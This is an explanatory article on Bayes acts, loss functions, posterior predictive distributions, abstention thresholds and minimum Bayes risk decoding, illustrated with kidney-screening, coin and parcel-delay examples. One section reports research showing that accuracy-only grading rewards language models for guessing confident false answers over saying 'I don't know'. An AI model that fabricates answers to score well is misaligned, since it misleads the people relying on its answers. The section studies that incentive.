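# Bayes estimators and reading a model's predictive distribution as beliefs for decisions

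## What a Bayes estimator is

A Bayes estimator is the estimate with the lowest expected loss under a probability distribution over the unknown quantity. For actions that are not estimates, such as ordering a medical test or taking a bet, the choice with the lowest expected loss is called a Bayes act. The answer depends only on the distribution, which describes how likely each possibility is, and the loss, which measures how bad each mistake would be. Bayesian statisticians traditionally compute the distribution from a prior opinion and some data. Machine-learning researchers often take it from a trained model and treat the model's output as beliefs.

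In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used patient records from a US national health survey to ask language models whether to screen each patient for chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man with no hypertension, no diabetes and a body mass index of 24.4. One version of the prompt sets the loss from failing to screen a sick patient at nine times the loss from screening a healthy one.

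Whether the man has the disease is the state, z, which equals 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. Screening him and not screening him are the two possible actions, a. The loss l(a, z) is a number for how bad action a turns out to be when the state is z:

| | Disease (z = 1) | No disease (z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 0 | 1 |
| Do not screen | 9 | 0 |

Economists usually maximise utility, which is the negative of the loss that statisticians minimise. The table leaves out the patient's age and blood pressure because they bear on how likely the disease is, not on how bad it would be to miss it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) impose this restriction on purpose in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If preferences could vary freely with the evidence, they alone could explain any pattern of choices, and we could infer nothing about beliefs from those choices.

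Beliefs are the remaining part: a probability p(z) for each state. About 18% of the patients in Smolin and Wilder's test data had the disease, so a doctor who knew nothing else about the man might start from 0.18. Screening then has an expected loss of 0.82 × 1 = 0.82, and not screening has an expected loss of 0.18 × 9 = 1.62. The doctor should screen. If the man's profile brought the probability down to 0.04, the figures would be 0.96 and 0.36, and the doctor should leave him alone (the switch comes at 10%). In general:

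Bayes act = argmin over a of E_p[l(a, z)]

Here E_p means the average over states, weighted by the probabilities p, and "argmin over a" means the action that makes this average smallest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) defines the optimal action this way and uses the name Bayes estimator only when the action is an estimate of something, such as a number for how well the man's kidneys filter blood. More than one action can be optimal. At a probability of exactly 10%, screening and not screening both have an expected loss of 0.9, so either is a Bayes act.

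### Where the beliefs come from: a coin of unknown bias

Bayes' rule is the textbook way to get from data to beliefs. The standard illustration is a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing heads. Before the first toss, a Bayesian writes down a prior, which is a distribution over the possible values of θ. The uniform prior weights all values from 0 to 1 equally. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses under each value of θ, and for a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses it equals θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is the posterior, which describes where θ probably lies given the tosses.

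A decision about the next toss needs a probability for heads on that toss, and not a whole distribution over θ. Averaging θ over the posterior supplies it:

P(heads next) = ∫ θ · θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dθ ÷ ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dθ = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers r and s, the integral of θ^r (1 − θ)^s over that range is r! s!/(r + s + 1)!, and almost everything cancels when we substitute the two cases. Averaging over parameters in this way gives what statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution.

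With no tosses the formula gives 1/2, after two heads in two tosses it gives 3/4, and after 90 heads in 100 it gives 0.89, close to the raw frequency. Hoff's lecture notes *Bayes estimators* (2013) cover a wider family of priors, the beta distributions, and treat each one as roughly equivalent to a set of tosses already seen. A prior worth h heads and t tails gives the estimate (h + k)/(h + t + n) after k heads in n tosses. The uniform prior is worth one head and one tail. Someone who has handled many ordinary coins might start with fifty of each, and two heads in two tosses would then raise their estimate only to 52/102, or 0.51. The estimate of 3/4 therefore depends on the uniform prior as much as on the tosses.

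The posterior predictive probability of heads, 0.75, is a belief about the next toss. The Bayes estimate of θ under squared-error loss is also 0.75, because the best estimate under that loss is the posterior mean. If the loss were the absolute error, the best estimate of θ would be about 0.79, but the probability of heads on the next toss would still be 0.75.

Acting on the single most plausible θ, instead of averaging over θ, can lead to bad decisions. After two heads, the value of θ that best fits the data is 1. Under θ = 1, a bet that wins 1 if the next toss is heads and loses 9 if it is tails is a certain gain. Under the posterior predictive, which gives tails a probability of 0.25, the same bet loses 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 on average. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, warns against acting on a single θ because doing so ignores uncertainty about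 the parameter, and the agent may do worse than its own estimate predicted. Simeone also shows that the posterior predictive takes the place in the decision rule that the true distribution would take if the agent knew it. This works because averaging the loss over z for each θ, and then over θ, gives the same number as averaging it once under the posterior predictive.

### Posterior expected loss, frequentist risk and Bayes risk

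Writers on this subject use three different averages of the same loss, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) defines all three together. To compare them, consider an invented example in which a questionnaire flags 90% of people with kidney disease and 40% of people without it, and 20% of those who fill it in have the disease. Out of 100 people, 18 are sick and flagged, 32 are healthy and flagged, 2 are sick and unflagged, and 48 are healthy and unflagged. The probability of disease is 18/50 = 0.36 after a flag and 2/50 = 0.04 without one.

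The posterior expected loss of an action is its loss averaged over states, with the data held fixed. For a flagged patient it is 0.64 for screening and 3.24 for not screening. For an unflagged patient it is 0.96 for screening and 0.36 for not screening. This is the average in the definition of the Bayes act, with the posterior as p, and choosing the action with the smaller loss for each patient gives the rule "screen the flagged".

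Frequentist risk holds the state fixed and averages over the data that might have been observed. It applies to a rule, meaning a function from data to actions, rather than to a single action. Under the rule "screen the flagged", a sick person goes unflagged 10% of the time, so the risk for the sick is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. A healthy person gets a needless test 40% of the time, so the risk for the healthy is 0.4. The calculation uses no prior. But each rule has a separate risk for each state, so two rules may each be better in a different state.

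Bayes risk averages over states and data together. One can get it by weighting the frequentist risks by the prior: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. With two possible answers and two actions, only four deterministic rules exist:

| Rule | Risk if sick | Risk if healthy | Bayes risk (20% sick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Screen the flagged | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Screen nobody | 9 | 0 | 1.80 |
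| Screen the unflagged | 8.1 | 0.6 | 2.10 |

The rule with the lowest Bayes risk is the one that came from minimising posterior expected loss patient by patient. This holds in general, and the proof is short. Write δ(x) for the action that a rule δ takes on data x. Then

Bayes risk = Σ_z p(z) Σ_x p(x|z) l(δ(x), z) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_z p(z|x) l(δ(x), z)

The middle step applies Bayes' rule, p(z) p(x|z) = p(x) p(z|x), and changes the order of summation. The inner sum on the right is the posterior expected loss of the action taken on x. The decision rule's choice for each x affects only that x's term, so minimizing each term minimizes the total. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36, which is again 0.50.

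Hoff proves the same result with integrals and adds the converse. If some rule has a finite Bayes risk, then any rule that minimises Bayes risk also minimises posterior expected loss on every dataset, except perhaps on a set of datasets with probability zero. Some textbooks therefore define the Bayes estimator as the rule that minimises posterior expected loss and others as the rule that minimises Bayes risk, and for most purposes the choice does not matter.

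It matters a great deal for computation, though. The patient profiles in Smolin and Wilder's study have twelve entries. Even if each entry were only a yes or no, there would be 4,096 possible profiles and 2^4096 possible screening rules, far too many to search. Computing two expected losses for a single patient is easy, and it gives the action that the best of those rules would take for that patient.

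The equivalence depends on having a single prior. Lim studies decision-makers who hold a set of priors and guard against the worst of them. Their best plan before seeing the data can differ from their best action after seeing it. In one of Lim's examples, a policymaker chooses between approving and rejecting a policy regardless of the data. If she judges each plan by its worst case over her priors, the two plans tie, and Lim assumes that she then approves. If she instead finds the worst case separately for each possible result and averages these, approval is worse than rejection whenever the data are informative, so she rejects the policy. This problem does not arise with a single predictive distribution.

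The statistician Abraham Wald gave the theory its general form. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, used the name "Bayes solution" for the procedure with the lowest expected risk under a given prior. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, remarks that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that where it does exist the experimenter usually doesn't know it. Bayes solutions interested him mainly because of a theorem. Under certain conditions, if a rule is not a Bayes solution for any prior, some Bayes solution does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the table above, "screen the unflagged" is worse than "screen the flagged" for both the sick and the healthy, so no prior makes it the best rule. Each of the other rules is best under some prior. "Screen everyone" is best if half the patients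 are sick, and "screen nobody" is best if only 1% are.

Leonard Savage, following Frank Ramsey's work of the 1920s, interpreted the prior distribution as the decision-maker's own degrees of belief, which Wald had avoided doing. On this view there is always a prior to use, because the prior is whatever the person believes.

### Putting a trained model's output in place of p

Bayes' rule does not appear in the definition of the Bayes act. The formula needs some distribution over states and a loss, and it works in the same way wherever the distribution came from. Bickford Smith and colleagues make use of this freedom. They write p_n(z) for the distribution that a machine-learning method gives after training on n data points, and they allow the method to be almost anything. Conditioning a prior on data is one option, and training a neural network is another. They then take p_n(z) to be the beliefs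 and choose

argmin over a of E_{p_n}[l(a, z)]

Simeone considers the same substitution for a fixed predictor given to an agent, where the agent treats the predictor's output as if it were the true posterior. Reading a trained model's predictive distribution as beliefs for decisions means making this substitution and calling the resulting action the Bayes act.

The action is then optimal relative to the model's probabilities, but Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee that those probabilities match reality. Suppose a model gives the 70-year-old man a 15% chance of kidney disease. The expected loss, averaged using the model's own probabilities, is 0.85 for screening and 1.35 for not screening, so the Bayes act is to screen. Now suppose only 5% of the patients to whom the model gives a 15% chance have the disease. The realised loss, averaged over what actually happens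 to these patients, is then 0.95 per patient if the clinic screens them all and 0.45 if it screens none.

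## How a loss function turns a distribution into an action

Two people with the same beliefs can reasonably act differently, because the same mistake may be worse for one than for the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model predicts how many days late a parcel will arrive, with probability 0.4 for no delay, 0.3 for one day, 0.2 for two days and 0.1 for ten days. The best single-number estimate of the delay could be 0, 1 or 1.7 days, depending on the loss function.

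### Four losses and one distribution

Squared-error loss is (a − z)², the square of the gap between the estimate a and the outcome z. If the distribution has mean m, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E_p[(a − z)²] = (a − m)² + Var(z)

Under squared loss, the best estimate a of an unknown z is its mean m. To show this, we can write a − z as (a − m) + (m − z) and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero because z equals m on average, which leaves (a − m)² plus the variance of z. The variance does not depend on a, so the expected loss is smallest when a = m. For the parcel, the mean is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 days. More than half of that comes from the ten-day delay, which has only a 10% chance of happening.

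Absolute-error loss is |a − z|, so an error of five days is five times as bad as an error of one day, not 25 times. Raising the estimate by a small step adds the step's length to the loss if the outcome lies at or below the estimate, and subtracts it if the outcome lies above. Between 0 and 1, the probabilities of these two cases are 0.4 and 0.6, so the expected loss falls by 0.2 over that day. Between 1 and 2, they are 0.7 and 0.3, so it rises by 0.4. The best estimate is therefore 1, the median.

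0-1 loss is 0 for an exactly right answer and 1 for any other. The expected loss of answering a is 1 − p(a), which is lowest when a is the most probable state, the mode. For the parcel, the mode is 0 days, which has a 60% chance of being wrong.

Log loss applies when the action is itself a distribution q over the states. The loss is −log q(z), which is small if q gave a high probability to what happened and infinite if q gave it none. Its expected value also splits in two:

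E_p[−log q(z)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The Shannon entropy of the beliefs is H(p) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z)), measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, so −KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log(q(z)/p(z)) is at most Σ p(z)(q(z)/p(z) − 1), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero when q equals p, so reporting the belief distribution itself minimizes the expected log loss. Statisticians call losses with this property proper scoring rules. Reporting the four parcel probabilities gives an expected log loss of 1.28, using natural logarithms, while reporting 0.25 for each outcome gives 1.39.

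Gutmann (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling and Reasoning Notes (Decision making)*, sets out these four results side by side for students. The expected losses for the parcel show how much the choice of loss matters:

| Estimate | Squared error | Absolute error | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days (mode) | 11.10 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 day (median) | 8.70 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 1.7 days (mean) | 8.21 | 1.78 | 1.00 |

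If the long delay were a hundred days instead of ten, the mean would rise to 10.7 days, but the median and mode would stay the same.

A loss function can penalize late and early errors differently. Suppose a shop that promises a delivery date loses 4 for each day the parcel arrives after the promise and 1 for each day it arrives before. Promising one more day adds 1 times the probability that the parcel arrives by the current promised day and subtracts 4 times the probability that it arrives later. The expected loss stops falling once the probability of arrival by the promised day reaches 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the shop minimizes its expected loss by promising two days. If early and late days had equal losses, the same calculation would give the median.

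### Yes-or-no actions

Screening a patient has the same structure with only two states. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, which is screening a healthy person, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, which is missing a sick one. If the probability of disease is p, screening has expected loss (1 − p) c_FP and not screening has expected loss p c_FN. Screening is better when p is above the value that makes the two equal:

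p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With the costs of 1 and 9 used for kidney disease, p* is 1/10. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. A clinic that considered a missed case three times as bad as a needless test would have a threshold of 25%, so it would not screen a patient with a 15% chance of disease, whereas a clinic with the 10% threshold would.

The formula assumes that correct decisions have zero loss. If screening has a loss of 1 for everybody, sick or healthy, then c_FN should be the amount by which screening reduces a sick person's loss, 9 − 1 = 8, and the threshold rises to 1/9. More generally, adding the same amount to the losses of both actions in one state does not change the Bayes act.

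An error in the probability adds expected loss only when it puts the probability on the wrong side of the threshold p*. If a model puts a patient at 80% when the right figure is 15%, the decision is the same and there is no extra loss. When the error does cross the threshold, the extra expected loss is the distance between the right probability and p*, multiplied by c_FP + c_FN. If the right figure is 12% and the model gives 8%, the clinic wrongly leaves the patient alone, and its expected loss rises by (0.12 − 0.10) × 10 = 0.2.

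### Declining to answer

Many decisions allow a third action, which is to say nothing. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, silence scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where 0 ≤ t < 1. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering is better than silence exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

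The rule is much older than language models. Chow proved in 1970 that a recogniser which may reject a case does best by answering only above such a threshold. Researchers now write the scores in several ways:

| | Right | Wrong | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 |
| Reward for silence | 1 | 0 | t |
| Shifted reward | 1 − t | −t | 0 |

Each row comes from another by adding a constant to all three scores or multiplying them by the same positive number, so the threshold is t in every row.

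*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to explain why language models give confident false answers. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which is the case t = 0. Some answer always has a nonzero chance of being right, so "I don't know" is never the Bayes act, however unsure the model is. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, requesting a reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so under accuracy grading it still scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

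The proof is trivial, as they acknowledge. The explanation depends on the further claim that developers choose data, methods and models by these scores. Their journal paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence for this. They had four frontier models answer 4,326 factual questions, then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

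They propose stating t in the question so that a model can adjust. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2.) The four frontier models abstained more as t rose from 0 to 0.9, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that never answered would have done better.

Smaller models respond mainly to the prompt's wording. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve checkpoints, or saved training stages, of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in t lowered the rate by 5.5 points. An agent that follows the rule with fixed beliefs can't answer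 more questions when the penalty for errors rises.

The near-total abstention is harder to judge, because it would be the Bayes act for a model that gave almost all its answers less than an even chance of being right. Moon found that one model did so on 483 of 500 questions, and those answers were right 32% of the time. But the models' signals contained enough information to do better. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, converted the probability it gave to "true" into a calibrated probability of being right, and applied the threshold in code outside the model. At t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, compared with 7% of questions answered under the "I abstain" instruction.

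A threshold in code always responds to t, but it can still work badly if the probabilities are wrong. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure facts, the system scored worse than never answering at t = 0.75. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a separate component to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model, and released an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded t. Compared with a threshold on the original model's calibrated confidence, this raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the trained component did better than the original confidence threshold but still worse than never answering.

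### The lowest expected loss as a measure of uncertainty

Even the best action has some expected loss, and the size of that loss shows how much the remaining ignorance costs. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues adopt it as the definition of uncertainty, following DeGroot's work of 1962 and Dawid's of 1998. In symbols, with a* as the Bayes act,

h[p] = E_p[l(a*, z)]

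Under squared error the best estimate is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance, which for the parcel is 11.10 − 1.7² = 8.21. Under log loss the best report is p itself, and its expected loss is the entropy, 1.28. The lowest expected loss is 1.5 under absolute error and 0.6 under 0-1 loss, where it is the probability that the most likely answer is wrong. Which of these numbers best measures the model's uncertainty depends on the decision.

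Variance and entropy can respond very differently to the same change. If the long delay were a hundred days, the variance would rise from 8.21 to about 887, because a single estimate would miss by much more. The entropy would stay at 1.28, because it depends only on the probabilities and not on how far apart the outcomes are.

In the screening problem h is the smaller of 9p and 1 − p. It is highest at p = 0.1, where it equals 0.9. At p = 0.5 it is only 0.5, because the clinic will clearly screen and its only possible mistake is a needless test. A patient at 10% is therefore a more uncertain case for this clinic than a patient at 50%, although entropy and variance would both rank them the other way. A clinic that could afford a second opinion for only a few patients would look first at those near 10%. (On average, new evidence cannot raise h if the clinic updates by Bayes' rule.)

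This measure uses the model's own probabilities, so errors in them affect it too. A model that gives probability 1 to a wrong delivery date has zero uncertainty under all four losses.

### Why one best parameter is not enough

The earlier bet on a coin that has landed heads twice wins 1 on heads and loses 9 on tails, so it is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The posterior predictive probability of 0.75 therefore favors declining the bet, although the best-fitting bias of 1 would favor taking it.

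The estimate of 1 is a Bayes act, but for a different decision. Gutmann notes that maximum likelihood, which picks the best-fitting parameter, minimises the posterior expected 0-1 loss under a flat prior. It is the right choice for someone rewarded only for naming the parameter exactly. The bettor's loss depends on the next toss, so that estimate need not be good for betting.

Choosing a more cautious parameter helps only in part. Plugging in the posterior mean of 0.75 gives the same probability as the posterior predictive for a single toss, but not for several. Suppose a bet loses 9 if the next ten tosses are all heads and wins 1 otherwise. With a known bias of 0.75, the probability of ten heads is 0.75^10, or about 0.056, and the bet gains 0.44 on average. But after two heads and a uniform prior, the posterior density of the bias θ is 3θ², and the average of θ^10 is 3/13, or about 0.23,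 so the bet loses 1.31 on average. The plug-in calculation leaves out the possibility that the bias is well above 0.75, which would make ten heads much more likely.

Posterior averaging also has a general justification, which Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, prove in a few lines. Suppose a forecaster must choose one distribution q for the next observation, and measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution that the true parameter θ would give. The forecaster doesn't know θ, so average that error over the posterior. If m is the posterior predictive, the average comes to

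E_posterior[KL(p_θ‖q)] = E_posterior[KL(p_θ‖m)] + KL(m‖q)

The first term on the right does not involve q, and the second is zero only when q equals m. For a single toss after two heads, the first term is about 0.10. Forecasting heads with certainty makes the second term infinite, because tails has zero probability under q but positive probability under the posterior.

The proof assumes that the true distribution belongs to the model's family and that the posterior weights are sensible. Shalizi doubts the second assumption. In *Predictive Distributions in Statistics* (2026), he concedes that the Bayesian method is far more straightforward than its frequentist rivals, and that a plug-in doesn't account for the possibility that the observed data could have come out differently. But both methods converge on the true distribution under suitable conditions, and before then it isn't obvious to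 him that the extra spread of the Bayesian forecast gets anything right. He thinks the Bayesian method accepts more bias for less variance, and someone might prefer the opposite. He has a point about the source of the spread in the coin example, since a prior worth fifty heads and fifty tails would have produced much less. The two forecasts also quickly become similar as the number of tosses grows. Plug-ins are most dangerous when data are scarce or the stakes are lopsided, and both are true of a 9-to-1 bet after two tosses.

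### Why sampling an answer is not the Bayes act

A language model usually produces text by sampling each token from its predictive distribution. If that distribution expresses beliefs about the right answer, sampling from it is a poor way to choose one. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to another, and those probabilities are right. Always giving the more probable answer is correct 70% of the time, while sampling is correct 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

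With any number of answers, sampling is right with probability Σ p(z)², which can't exceed the largest p(z) because it is a weighted average of the probabilities. Under squared error, a sampled estimate has exactly twice the expected loss of the mean, because the expected squared gap between two independent draws is twice the variance. For the parcel's delay, the expected loss is 16.42 for a sampled estimate and 8.21 for the mean.

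Simeone gives a general argument that some fixed action is always at least as good as a random policy. The policy's expected utility is the average of its actions' expected utilities, weighted by how often it takes each one, and an average can't be higher than its largest member. An agent may have other reasons to randomise, such as exploring options it knows little about or keeping an opponent from predicting it. Those reasons change the decision problem, because the action then affects what the agent learns or what the opponent does.

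### Choosing a text by minimum Bayes risk

Always taking the most probable output often goes wrong for text, because a model's distribution covers whole strings and many strings can express the same answer. Suppose a model asked about a meeting gives probability 0.4 to "It is cancelled" and 0.2 each to "It's on Tuesday", "Tuesday" and "The meeting is on Tuesday". The most probable string is "It is cancelled", but the model gives a total of 0.6 to the meeting being on Tuesday. Picking the most probable string is the Bayes act only if every other wording counts as completely wrong.

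Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, map each string to the answer it expresses and add up the probabilities of strings that express the same answer. If the task has a single correct label and 0-1 loss, the Bayes act is the most common answer among the model's samples. Other tasks need other losses. For example, a mistranslated word should incur a smaller loss than a translation about something else, but 0-1 loss treats the two alike.

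Minimum Bayes risk decoding handles the general case. Speech and translation researchers developed it in the early 2000s, and by "Bayes risk" they mean the expected loss of one output for one input. The model generates N texts y_1, …, y_N, and the program returns the candidate h with the lowest average loss against them:

h* = argmin over h of (1/N) Σ_i l(h, y_i)

Each sample stands in for a possible correct answer, so a candidate's average loss against the samples approximates its expected loss under the model's distribution. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) describes the common practice of using the same samples as both the candidates and the evidence. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) explains geometrically that the method selects the text nearest the centre of the samples, with distances defined by the loss.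 For translation and other writing, researchers usually measure closeness with an automatic score of how similar two sentences are. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) justifies using the method for these tasks on the grounds that a text's probability under the model does not reliably match what people prefer.

The drawback is computing time, because N samples give about N² pairs to compare. According to the speech-recognition study, the chosen text's expected quality approaches its limit at a rate of 1/√N under mild assumptions. Halving the remaining shortfall therefore takes four times as many samples and about sixteen times as many comparisons.

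Choosing among samples also limits the answer to what the model generated. Suppose the parcel distribution is represented by ten samples: four zeros, three ones, two twos and a ten. Under squared error, the best sample is 2, with an average loss of 8.30. The mean, 1.7, has a lower average loss, 8.21, but it isn't among the samples. Tomov and colleagues therefore compute the Bayes act directly wherever the answers have enough structure. For a question with several correct answers, they count each wrongly included or wrongly omitted item as one error, so the Bayes act is to include every item that appears in at least half the samples.

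Suppose we sample three answers to the question "Which oceans border the United States?" The first lists the Pacific and the Atlantic, the second the Atlantic and the Arctic, and the third the Pacific and the Arctic. Each ocean appears in two of the three samples, so the computed answer includes all three oceans. Its average loss is 1, while each sample has an average loss of 4/3. The full list happens to be correct, although none of the samples gave it. The calculation takes time proportional to N because the program only counts.

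Programs often encode the meaning of a sentence as a point on a sphere. For answers encoded this way, the Bayes act under cosine distance is the average of the points, scaled back to the surface. Tomov and colleagues tested the approach on questions with one answer, questions with several, summarisation and translation. The computed answers consistently beat both beam search, which looks for a highly probable string, and self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over samples. Choosing a loss suited to the task can therefore get better answers from the same model with no further training.

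They also use the minimum expected loss as a warning sign, and they prove that it can underestimate the samples' expected distance from the correct answer, z*, but never overestimate it. The Bayes act has the lowest expected distance from the model's samples, so the expected distance from the samples to z* is at least as large. A large minimum therefore means that the samples are on average far from z*, but a small one doesn't mean that they are close, because every sample could contain the same mistake.

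The same limit applies when these methods are used to reduce false answers. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) defines the risk under the true distribution of valid responses, but estimates it from samples because nobody can compute that distribution. The method can discard a fabrication that appears in one sample out of twenty, but it will keep one that appears in nineteen.

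## How training produces a predictive distribution

People who call a trained model a Bayes estimator often mean that it supplies beliefs for a later decision. A clinic, for example, might combine a model's 15% chance of kidney disease with a table of losses to decide whether to screen. The term can also mean that the model's output is already the best action under its training loss. A network trained under squared error should output 1.7 days for the parcel described earlier, because the mean is the Bayes act under that loss. The mean isn't enough for the shop that loses four times as much for a late day as for an early one. The shop needs the delay that the parcel has an 80% chance of not exceeding, and distributions with the same mean can have very different 80th percentiles.

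Under log loss, an action is a whole distribution, and the best one to report is the belief distribution itself. So a model that does as well as possible on log loss gives probabilities that anyone can combine with a different loss to make a decision. Developers train most classifiers and almost all language models with log loss.

### The best possible predictor

Suppose that pairs of an input x and a state z come from some distribution p(x, z), as patients' profiles and disease statuses do in a health survey. A model sees x and outputs a distribution q(z|x). For a single x, the expected log loss is the entropy of the real conditional distribution p(z|x) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it to q, by the same algebra as for the parcel. Averaging over x gives

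E[−log q(z|x)] = E_x[H(p(·|x))] + E_x[KL(p(·|x)‖q(·|x))]

The model does not affect the entropy term. The divergence term is never negative, and it is zero only if q(z|x) equals p(z|x) for essentially every x that occurs. So the true conditional distribution has the lowest expected log loss. Statisticians call it the population minimiser because the average is over the whole distribution rather than a sample.

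If 15% of the patients with a certain profile have the disease, a model that predicts a 15% chance for each of them has an expected log loss of 0.423. A model that predicts 25% has an expected log loss of 0.452. The difference, about 0.030, is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's.

"True" here means true given the inputs. If the survey had also recorded a blood test, the best probability for the same man would probably be different, and each probability would be correct for a model given the corresponding inputs.

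The result for squared error has the same shape. Wakayama (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training*, splits the expected loss of a predictor f into

E[(f(x) − z)²] = E[(f(x) − E[z|x])²] + E[Var(z|x)]

The variance term does not depend on f, so the best f is the conditional mean. Wakayama calls the other term the Bayes gap, which is the only part that better training can reduce. If z is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, the conditional mean is the probability of disease. A network trained under squared error on yes-or-no labels therefore estimates the same probability as one trained under log loss. Richard and Lippmann proved this for neural network classifiers in 1991, for both losses and any number of classes, and described the outputs as estimates of Bayesian posterior probabilities. The word "Bayesian" can mislead here, because the proof involves no prior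 over the network's weights and the posterior is the probability of a class given the input.

### What real training lacks

The proof assumes unlimited data, a model class that contains the true conditional distribution, and an optimiser that finds the minimum, and real training has none of these.

Training on a finite sample lowers the average loss over the cases in that sample. Few patients share exactly the same age, weight and blood pressure, so a flexible enough model can bring this loss almost to zero by assigning a probability near 1 to whatever happened to each patient. Developers avoid this by stopping early, penalising large parameter values or checking against held-out cases. These measures favour some models over others for reasons that the proof does not cover.

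More data does not fix a model class that is too small. Suppose patients fall into three evenly spaced weight groups of equal size, and a disease affects 20% of the light group, 5% of the middle group and 20% of the heavy group. A logistic regression on weight alone cannot fit a risk that falls and then rises with weight, so its best fit is 15% for everyone. A clinic that screens patients above a 10% risk would then screen the middle group, whose real risk is half that threshold.

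Incomplete optimisation is harder to reason about, since nobody knows how far a large network stops from its best possible weights. But even far from that optimum, a model's probabilities can be trustworthy in the limited sense of being calibrated, which means that things it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that calibration of a model's top answer is equivalent to a weak kind of optimality, in which no rule of the form "whenever the top answer has this probability, change it to that" would lower the expected log loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% and scaling up the other answers to match would reduce the loss by 0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023 per question. They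 then assume that long training on log loss finds improvements this simple. This assumption is unproven, but it seems plausible because it requires much less of training than reaching a global optimum.

### Training on simulated tasks

A program can generate unlimited training data. Given a chosen prior, it draws a parameter θ, draws some data points under θ, and hides the last one. A network predicts the hidden point from the others, and a step of gradient descent lowers the log loss on that point. The program then draws a new θ and repeats the cycle, perhaps millions of times.

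The network's input is now an entire dataset D, and the proof above applies with D in place of x. The best output is the probability of the next point given D, in the world that the simulator defines. In that world θ came from the prior and the data came from θ, so

p(next | D) = ∫ p(next | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

which is the posterior predictive distribution. The network never sees θ, and nobody has to compute a posterior. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the main computing cost comes once, in training, and each new dataset then needs only a single pass through the network.

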